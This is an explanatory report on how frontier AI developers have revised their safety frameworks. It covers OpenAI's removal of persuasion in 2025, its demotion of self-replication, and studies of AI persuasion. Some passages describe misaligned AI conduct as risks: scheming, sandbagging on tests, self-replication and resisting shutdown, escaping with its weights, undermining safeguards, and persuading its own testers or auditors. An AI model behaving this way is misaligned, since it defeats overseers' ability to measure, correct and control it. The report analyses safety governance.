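# How frontier AI developers have changed the risks their safety frameworks cover

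## What a safety framework is and how a risk gets into one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, what test result it will treat as dangerous, and what it will do when a model produces that result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each publish one. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Developers mostly handle everyday faults, such as biased or careless answers, under other policies.

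Companies first wrote these documents as voluntary promises. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, although the European Union and California now attach legal duties to frameworks.

Developers often revise their frameworks. A revision may add a risk to test for or remove an old one. It may also keep the same list of risks but change what has to happen before the developer acts, which a reader who checks only the list will miss.

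### From a risk to a consequence

A complete framework links five parts: a risk category, a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation and a consequence. Suppose an invented developer, Alder, adds cyberattack to its framework as a risk category. Without the other four parts, that category is only a heading.

The threat model is an account of how a model's capability would lead to harm. In Alder's, a small criminal gang wants to shut down a town's waterworks and demand a ransom. The gang has money and patience, but none of its members can find an unknown flaw in the control software and turn it into a working attack. A model with that skill would give the gang the expertise it lacks.

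Alder derives its threshold from this. The threshold is the level of capability at which Alder has to act, and a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended control systems without human help. To test a model, Alder builds replicas of twenty control systems, plants a flaw in each and has the model try to break in. A model that breaks into five or more counts as crossing the threshold. Alder promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have held out against a month of attacks by outside testers.

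Alder makes two substitutions here. Nobody can measure the chance that a gang will attack a waterworks next year, so Alder looks at what the model can do. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes this as using capability levels as a proxy for risk. Alder then takes performance on twenty replicas as a sign of the capability itself. Either step can go wrong. A threshold may be worded so loosely that two careful people disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Pistillo's example is "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase OpenAI's first framework used about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A test may also miss what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

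*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between threshold and consequence as an if-then relationship with a measurement on each side. If the measure of risk reaches its limit (five break-ins), the measure of control must reach its required level (a month without a breach). If the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause development or deployment. Under this approach, Alder would also state the most risk it is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity, before setting the limit. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell why the limit is five break-ins and not two.

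Real frameworks rarely go this far. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

One example of the chain in practice is OpenAI's review of o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under the 2025 version of its framework. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evaluation results in three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models. The group concluded that neither model reached High, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment. In September 2026,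 by contrast, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the threshold for Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

### How a category gets in

In most cases, the developer chooses which risks go into its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks concentrate on categories the developer fixed in advance, typically weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack. They also found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has yet identified.

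Some developers state a test for which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that Meta's first framework had a similar criterion, that a catastrophic outcome should be "net new". People can disagree about what counts as "new" or "severe". A harm that people can already cause by other means may not count as new, and one spread thinly over millions of people may not count as severe, even if the total is large.

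A capability can also appear before anyone has created a category for it. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo observes that by early 2025 newer models, including OpenAI's o1, had drawn attention to scheming, which the framework did not cover. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share.

Some risks are neither fully included in a framework nor left out. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had Research Categories, which are capabilities it studies without setting thresholds, alongside its Tracked Categories, which have thresholds with consequences. Anthropic for a time listed capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards but whose exact threshold was "not clear at present". A developer can keep a risk on such a list until it understands the risk better, and can also move a risk there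 from the main list.

### Six ways a revision can change coverage

A revision can alter what a framework covers in any of these ways:

- The developer adds a category. Alder, for instance, begins to test for mass manipulation as well. Google DeepMind (2025) made an addition of this kind when it took up harmful manipulation in September of that year.
- The developer removes a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025, a decision that the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised.
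- The developer splits a category. Alder could replace cyberattack with two headings, finding flaws and carrying out attacks, and give each its own threshold. A model that is fairly good at both might have crossed the old threshold and yet cross neither of the new ones.
- The developer demotes a category. The name stays in the document and the research goes on, but no result obliges the company to do anything.
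- The developer redefines a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.
- The developer changes the consequence. Meta's framework used to have "Do not release" against its high-risk level. Since April 2026 the entry has been "Deploy with mitigations", as Zhu's comparison of the two texts shows.

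Added or removed risk categories are easy to spot by comparing the lists in two versions of a framework, but a new threshold or consequence can change the framework more.

If Alder's latest model breaks into seven of the twenty replicas, it crosses the threshold of five and has to wait for its month of outside testing. Alder could avoid the wait by raising the threshold to ten before the launch. The same model with the same score would then be below the threshold, and Alder could release it the next day with no special safeguards. Alder could also keep the threshold at five but change its promise from "will not release" to "will consider additional safeguards". The model would still cross the threshold, and Alder could truthfully announce that it did and still release it the next day. Neither change would alter the framework's list of risk categories.

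If Alder adds mass manipulation to its framework with a threshold far beyond any present model, the framework gets a page longer and every launch proceeds as planned. Dropping a nuclear category whose threshold none of its models has ever come close to would not affect any current release either. It would still be a real loss, because a later model might come close and nobody would be testing for it.

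The effect of a redefinition depends on how the models score. Raising the mark from five to ten changes the outcome for a model that scores seven, but not for one that scores two or fifteen. Lowering the mark to three would catch models that a mark of five lets through. Removing cyberattack altogether would have freed Alder's model as surely as doubling the pass mark, and it would be worse in one respect, because without an evaluation outsiders would have no score to dispute.

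Real redefinitions are seldom as clear as a change from five to ten. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold for AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" instead and omits the 2x figure, which would have helped outsiders judge the change. It is hard to tell whether the threshold rose or fell, but Zhu counts the change as a weakening.

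Zhu also separates changes of substance from changes of wording. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold or consequence, who is responsible for it, how firmly it binds the developer, or what the developer will disclose. Zhu ranks verbs by firmness, from "must" and "will" down to "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend", so Alder's rewritten promise drops two levels. If Alder undertakes to test for attacks on infrastructure, "including" water and power, deleting water narrows the undertaking, but if the list follows "for example", the same deletion leaves it intact because the items are only illustrations. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their revisions fully identify only about a third of the changes that are material by this standard.

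### From responsible scaling to the Seoul commitments

The idea behind these documents took shape in 2023 as "responsible scaling". Scaling means training ever more capable models, chiefly by using more computing power. Pistillo calls the core of the idea "evaluation-gated scaling", citing 2023 texts by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by the researcher Evan Hubinger. A developer states in advance which capabilities would make further scaling too dangerous without more protection, tests for them as it scales, and pauses if the protection is not ready.

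Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding AI Safety Level, its term for a graded set of safeguards. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. OpenAI called it "a living document", so the company expected from the start to revise it. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024.

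Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Pistillo's summary, they agreed to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable unless adequately mitigated, identify and apply mitigations, and develop governance frameworks for this work. The commitments set out a procedure but let each company choose which risks to apply it to.

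The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish. Evidently prompted by the deadline, Meta published on 3 February, Microsoft on the 8th, and Amazon on the 9th, and xAI released a draft on the 10th. OpenAI did not revise its framework for the summit. In an update on its voluntary commitments that month, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its December 2023 document and said that a new version, with refined risk thresholds, would follow later in the year. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks.

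### Versions and dates

The table gives the labelled public versions from six developers up to September 2026, from the inventory in Zhu's study.

| Developer | Framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023; 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023; 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 3.1, 2 April 2026; 3.2, 29 April 2026; 3.3, 26 May 2026; 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
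| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024; 2.0, 4 February 2025; 3.0, 22 September 2025; 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1, 3 February 2025; 2, 7 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1, 8 February 2025; second version, February 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; from December 2025, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts, 10 and 20 February 2025; first full version, 20 August 2025; later versions, 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026 |

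Version numbers are at best a rough guide to how much a framework has changed. Zhu counted 86 material changes between Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0, five between 3.0 and 3.1, and one between xAI's two drafts. A developer can also change a framework without changing its version number, as Meta did in March 2025 when it replaced the version 1.1 file with an altered one. Zhu judged some of those alterations material.

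The table also leaves out companion documents, which developers publish alongside their frameworks, often to meet a legal duty. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026 has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in its Preparedness Framework (Microsoft's main document is also called the Frontier Governance Framework). A companion document can therefore cover a risk that is missing from the company's main list.

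OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 seems to have remained in force for some time after that. OpenAI still linked to it when it announced Astra's rating on 1 September, and the company was still grading its models High or Critical according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, published on 5 November.

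## OpenAI drops persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and a group covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. It demoted nuclear weapons to a Research Category in the same revision but did not make persuasion one. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had good grounds for the removal, and the best evidence came more than a year later.

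### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk that content from a model, whether a fixed text or a live conversation, would convince people to change their beliefs or to act on them. It graded a model by the strongest kind of human persuasion the model could produce in bulk at almost no cost. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes so much work, as when a campaigner talks to one voter at a time.

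| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a huge, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
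| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or below.

There is a very large gap between Medium, which involves persuading a stranger in a chat, and High, which involves matching someone who can sway a whole country. OpenAI did not say who would count as such a person or how a tester would compare a model with one, although its definition of High called for an empirical comparison. It did warn that all its levels were speculative.

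According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted on Twitter that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

### How OpenAI tested its models

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, describes separate persuasion tests for text and voice, with pass marks that OpenAI had registered in advance.

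To test persuasion through text, OpenAI had participants read articles by GPT-4o or talk with it as a chatbot about selected political topics. It compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it was in three of the twelve comparisons. OpenAI judged that the model's risk from text persuasion had just crossed into Medium.

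The voice test involved more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded clip and others held a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations. A week later, almost no effect remained (0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips). OpenAI rated voice Low for persuasion.

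Under the 2023 rules, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o scored Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories, so its overall rating was Medium.

In early 2025, OpenAI gave several later models the same persuasion rating, Medium. The rating appears in its *o3-mini system card*, its *GPT-4.5 system card*, and its *Deep research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that researches questions on the internet.

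By then OpenAI was also comparing its models with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The o3-mini card, as quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques*, put GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini "within the top 80-90th percentile of humans". According to AI News, OpenAI reserved "superhuman" for the 95th percentile and above. AI News also pointed out that a model may rank high because it sets out its reasoning neatly, without changing anyone's mind about a belief they care about. A percentile among forum users doesn't show how far a model is from the High level, that of a country-wide change agent.

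OpenAI said in its white paper for GPT-4.5 that it was revising its tests for real-world persuasion risks, such as spreading misleading information at scale, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI published the white paper on 27 February 2025 and dropped the persuasion category less than seven weeks later.

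### What replaced the category

OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) named three other ways of handling persuasion. The first was the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which OpenAI said prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views. The second was restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and the third was continuing to investigate misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI added that it was still studying the persuasive and emotional effects of its models.

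None of these measures replaces a risk category. The 2023 framework required OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and a High score would have held back the release. The Model Spec and the usage limits set rules for conduct, and investigators look for breaches once people are using the model. If a future model could sway public opinion across a country, the 2025 framework would not require OpenAI to find this out before launch or to delay the launch.

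Dropping persuasion had little immediate effect, because all four system cards had rated it Medium or lower, which did not block release. In the same revision, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from every category, saying they had played no operational role, so persuasion's Medium ratings would have disappeared even if the category had stayed. The lasting effect was to end the High threshold for persuasion and the duty to test for it.

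That loss immediately affected OpenAI's review of o3 and o4-mini, which did not cover persuasion. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, so it may still report persuasion results in a system card but has not promised to. Some press summaries in August 2026 still listed persuasion as a tracked risk, which was wrong under version 2. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, one of the risks that European rules specify.

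Persuasion is one of many risks outside the framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and finds that the framework deprioritises 21 of the repository's 24 categories. The paper also argues that OpenAI does not strictly require evaluations even for the risks it kept. By that reading, persuasion lost somewhat less protection than it seems.

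### Where the deception and social engineering tests went

In 2023, OpenAI placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access or information, for example by calling them and pretending to be from the IT department. OpenAI did not say in its 2025 change log what happened to these tests.

OpenAI does include both subjects in its new Research Categories, but it treats them more narrowly than before. It mentions social engineering under Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without a human directing it. It gives deception as an example under Undermining Safeguards, which concerns models that work against the controls placed on them. Neither category covers a fraudster who has a model write ten thousand telephone scripts for cheating pensioners, because a human is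 directing the work and the model is not attacking its own controls. In 2023, OpenAI had named scams and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) in its reasons for the Medium level of persuasion.

The consequences are weaker as well. For both Research Categories, OpenAI's stated response applies only once a model has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. OpenAI then has to show that its safeguards hold up against a misaligned or deceptive model. This requirement would not apply to a model that was extremely good at deceiving people but below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

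### The argument over the removal

OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the change by telling Axios that the framework exists to deal with catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*). In the framework, OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need society-wide solutions. It mentioned its support for state laws in Florida and California on content provenance, which means showing where a piece of media came from.

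Its formal reason was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. Since April 2025, OpenAI has made a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
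- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI did not say which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet, though the sentence excluding it refers to the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the last condition was the only technical ground he could find for the exclusion. He accepted part of that reasoning, agreeing that a framework for catastrophes may reasonably leave out a harm if society can cope with it after it starts. He also agreed that work on moderately persuasive models belongs elsewhere in OpenAI.

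Mowshowitz's objection concerns the upper levels. People influenced by a very persuasive model may no longer want to undo what it has done, so a harm that is reversible in theory may not be in practice. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince its own testers that it was not at that level. He doubts that any response by society could deal with such a model, and he thinks developers should be measuring the capability long before it reaches that level.

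*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, quoted experts who were divided. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of Brookings objected that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and those living in authoritarian states. Her objection is more to OpenAI's criteria than to how it applied them, since a harm to vulnerable individuals can be grave without killing thousands. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, saw a shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for OpenAI's existing usage rules, and said AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

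Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about developers demoting risks just as their systems "seem to be inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description because it had reached Medium. But OpenAI had also rated o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it kept biology and chemistry in its framework, so a rising score cannot fully explain why it dropped persuasion.

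One researcher, unnamed because his employer had not authorised him to speak, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good, as in research mentioned in the same article, where conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

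This is a reasonable argument against making persuasion a Tracked Category, but a weak one against making it a Research Category. OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm, including those that nobody can yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear weapons into this group partly because it could not fully study them outside a classified setting. If the problem with persuasion was that it is hard to measure, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category too, and it gave no separate reason for not doing so.

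### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provided much better measurements. It reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuading models included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 as well as models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, and were all instructed to rely on information.

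The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were top debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours on average, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The shifts below are in percentage points, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | Further shift with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
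| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

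The advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims the AI makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

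Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When the donors received a new bonus about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

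In 2023, OpenAI's Medium level for persuasion included a conversation "with a typical randomly-assigned individual", which closely describes the online workers in the top row of the table. The AI clearly beat them, but it is less clear that such models would have rated High. A debating champion is not a country-wide change agent, and 13 points on a policy question is far from convincing almost anyone of anything. Still, the old rules would have required OpenAI to decide whether the models rated High before each release, and to have safeguards if they did. One possible safeguard, based on the experiments, is a limit on the length and speed of messages.

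### Persuasion against the five conditions

Plausibility is the easiest condition for persuasion to meet, because OpenAI requires only an identifiable path to severe harm. For example, a model might persuade an engineer at a power company to give up passwords that an attacker needs. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems with their own aims could sway the people who audit them. But they note that a persuasive model still has to reach its targets, and that few people outside a paid study will spend fifteen minutes discussing policy online with a stranger.

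The case for "net new" is also good, though it depends on how the outcome is defined. OpenAI's condition allows an outcome to count as new because of its scale, its cost or who can bring it about, even though propaganda and fraud are old and a rich campaign could hire canvassers long before 2021. In 2023, OpenAI was worried about persuasion because it could be done cheaply. The canvassers in the study cost £140 an hour. A group that could never have afforded a thousand of them may now be able to use an AI model that persuades more effectively, at least in text.

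Researchers can measure whether a model changes opinions, as OpenAI did in 2024 and Hackenburg's group did on a much larger scale. But OpenAI also requires that a test closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody has shown how large a shift on an attitude scale would be enough to steal an election. Biological tests have a similar problem, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as making a weapon, but OpenAI still tracks biological risk. Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

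Large trials with human participants would also have been hard to fit into OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, whereas the four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. It did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion.

OpenAI's position is strongest on severity. Swinging an election kills nobody directly, and its cost in dollars is unknown. The experiments provide little evidence about severity, since they dealt with survey answers and sums of up to a pound. But OpenAI's definition of harm had changed only modestly. In 2023 it already limited the framework to risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and it still included persuasion. It reasoned then that a model at the upper levels could control states. OpenAI has not explained why it no longer considers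 that scenario a plausible threat model.

On the last condition, the follow-up survey gives OpenAI some support it did not have in 2025. If most of a conversation's effect fades within months, a mistaken belief seems correctable. But people act on beliefs while they hold them. The participants who donated to Save the Children did not get their money back when the effect faded, and a voter who is persuaded in the week of an election may change her mind back only after she has voted. In a working democracy the next election is a partial remedy, so a single swayed vote probably still does not meet OpenAI's condition. It would if the winner abolished elections, or if people talked to the same persuasive system every day and the effect never had time to fade. Hackenburg's group names repeated conversations as a question for further research.

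## OpenAI separates self-replication from self-improvement

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a category for model autonomy, meaning what a model can do without a person directing each step. It covered both AI self-improvement and self-replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a Tracked Category of its own and demoted self-replication to a Research Category. OpenAI said its account of how self-replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. That was a fair reason in 2025, but it has weakened since.

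### What model autonomy covered

In 2023 OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. The first was that people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse, and the model could adapt when conditions changed or when somebody tried to shut the operation down. The second was that a model needs autonomy before it can escape, improve itself or gather resources.

A model at the Low level could take single actions when explicitly told to. At Medium, it could reliably chain actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server from Amazon or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. It would also reach Medium if it could do well-specified coding tasks in a small practice codebase. At High, it could work in a production codebase on new, open-ended machine-learning tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement.

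A model would reach Critical if it could do any one of three things:

- survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit, with minimal human instruction
- escape with its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) despite the security in place
- do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency with which OpenAI uses computing power.

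OpenAI feared that autonomous research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which a system improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. For the other two abilities, it feared that a model that had escaped or copied itself would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

All three fell under OpenAI's general rule against developing a Critical model further except to make it safer. OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

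OpenAI also sketched tests of whether a model could buy server space, find and finish freelance jobs, or get through any important layer of the defences around its own weights. These were illustrations without real results, but OpenAI evidently thought in 2023 that it could test self-replication one step at a time.

The scale's High level covered only machine-learning work, so a model that was getting good at self-replication but was poor at AI research would have gone straight from Medium to Critical. Splitting the category was a sensible way to fix this gap, since OpenAI could then have given self-replication its own High level.

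### The new thresholds for self-improvement

Under version 2, a model reaches High in self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Because OpenAI fixed the year, the threshold cannot rise as its staff get used to better tools.

OpenAI defined the Critical level as fully automated AI research and gave two indicators of it. The leading indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

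The lagging indicator would come very late. If research ran at five times its 2024 speed for three months, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the old pace before it could confirm it had passed the threshold. OpenAI warns that such an acceleration could happen too fast for it to oversee and could threaten human control of the system. An early warning therefore depends on the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, but OpenAI did not say how it would recognise one.

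OpenAI also changed what a High rating requires. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model rated High in autonomy until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. In version 2, the only specific requirement for High self-improvement is a high standard of security controls, such as encryption and strict limits on who can access the model. OpenAI treats this level as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

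There is some logic to this, because a model that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly inside the company that builds it, so training it to refuse outsiders' requests would not help much. But before OpenAI lets its own staff widely use a model with High cybersecurity capability, it requires safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. It lists no such requirement for a model with High self-improvement capability, although its researchers would presumably use that model every day.

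At Critical, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough.

### What demotion changed

OpenAI said it made the split because self-improvement is a distinct risk that is plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and because it tests for self-improvement differently. It put two other parts of model autonomy, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, among the Research Categories because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". It added that both could qualify for tracking in future.

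The three abilities that had shared the Critical level in 2023 now led to very different responses:

| Ability at the 2023 Critical level | Place in version 2 | OpenAI's response in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving and replicating in the wild | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, a Research Category | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
| Escaping with its own weights | No category of its own | None specific to it |
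| Fully autonomous AI research | Critical level of AI Self-improvement | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |

OpenAI's only promised response to self-replication is to change the framework. OpenAI did not say what test result would lead it to make the change, how long the change would take, or what would happen in the meantime to the model that produced the result. The framework sets no threshold for self-replication, and no level of the capability requires OpenAI to add a safeguard. OpenAI does commit to developing the threat model, working on better tests, and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group also periodically considers whether the findings call for a change.

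OpenAI also narrowed its definition of self-replication. In 2023, a model met the definition if it could survive, cover its own costs and copy itself. Under version 2 of the framework, it must also be able to resist shutdown and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using any capability from a Tracked Category.

Suppose a model earns money from freelance work, rents a dozen servers and installs a copy of itself on each. Under the 2023 rules it would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it. Under version 2 it doesn't even meet the definition of the Research Category, because it has not done severe harm. If it broke into the servers instead of renting them, the cybersecurity category might cover it, but only if its hacking ability reached High.

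Much of the press coverage gave the opposite impression. Axios listed a model's attempts to replicate itself among several "new" research categories, although OpenAI had tracked replication since 2023. Fortune reported that some experts praised the revision for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI wrote in its change log that it was "moving" nuclear capabilities into the Research Categories, but listed replication only as part of a group it was introducing. OpenAI explained only in the body of the document that replication had been part of model autonomy.

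Mowshowitz objected to the demotion. In his view, OpenAI was assuming that self-replication is not worrying enough unless someone can name the specific harm the model would do. He thinks a developer cannot protect itself by defending only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when a model acts autonomously.

### Models that cheat on tests or weaken their safeguards

Two of the other Research Categories concern models that interfere with OpenAI's safety work. One is sandbagging, when a model behaves very differently in a test than it would in real use, usually by doing worse on purpose. OpenAI says that if it finds sandbagging, it will either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. For example, if a model solved four out of ten hacking problems and testers found signs that it had deliberately failed three others,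 OpenAI would have to treat it as able to solve at least seven.

This commitment is more useful than the one on self-replication because it affects how OpenAI rates a model in the Tracked Categories, but it works only if OpenAI notices the sandbagging.

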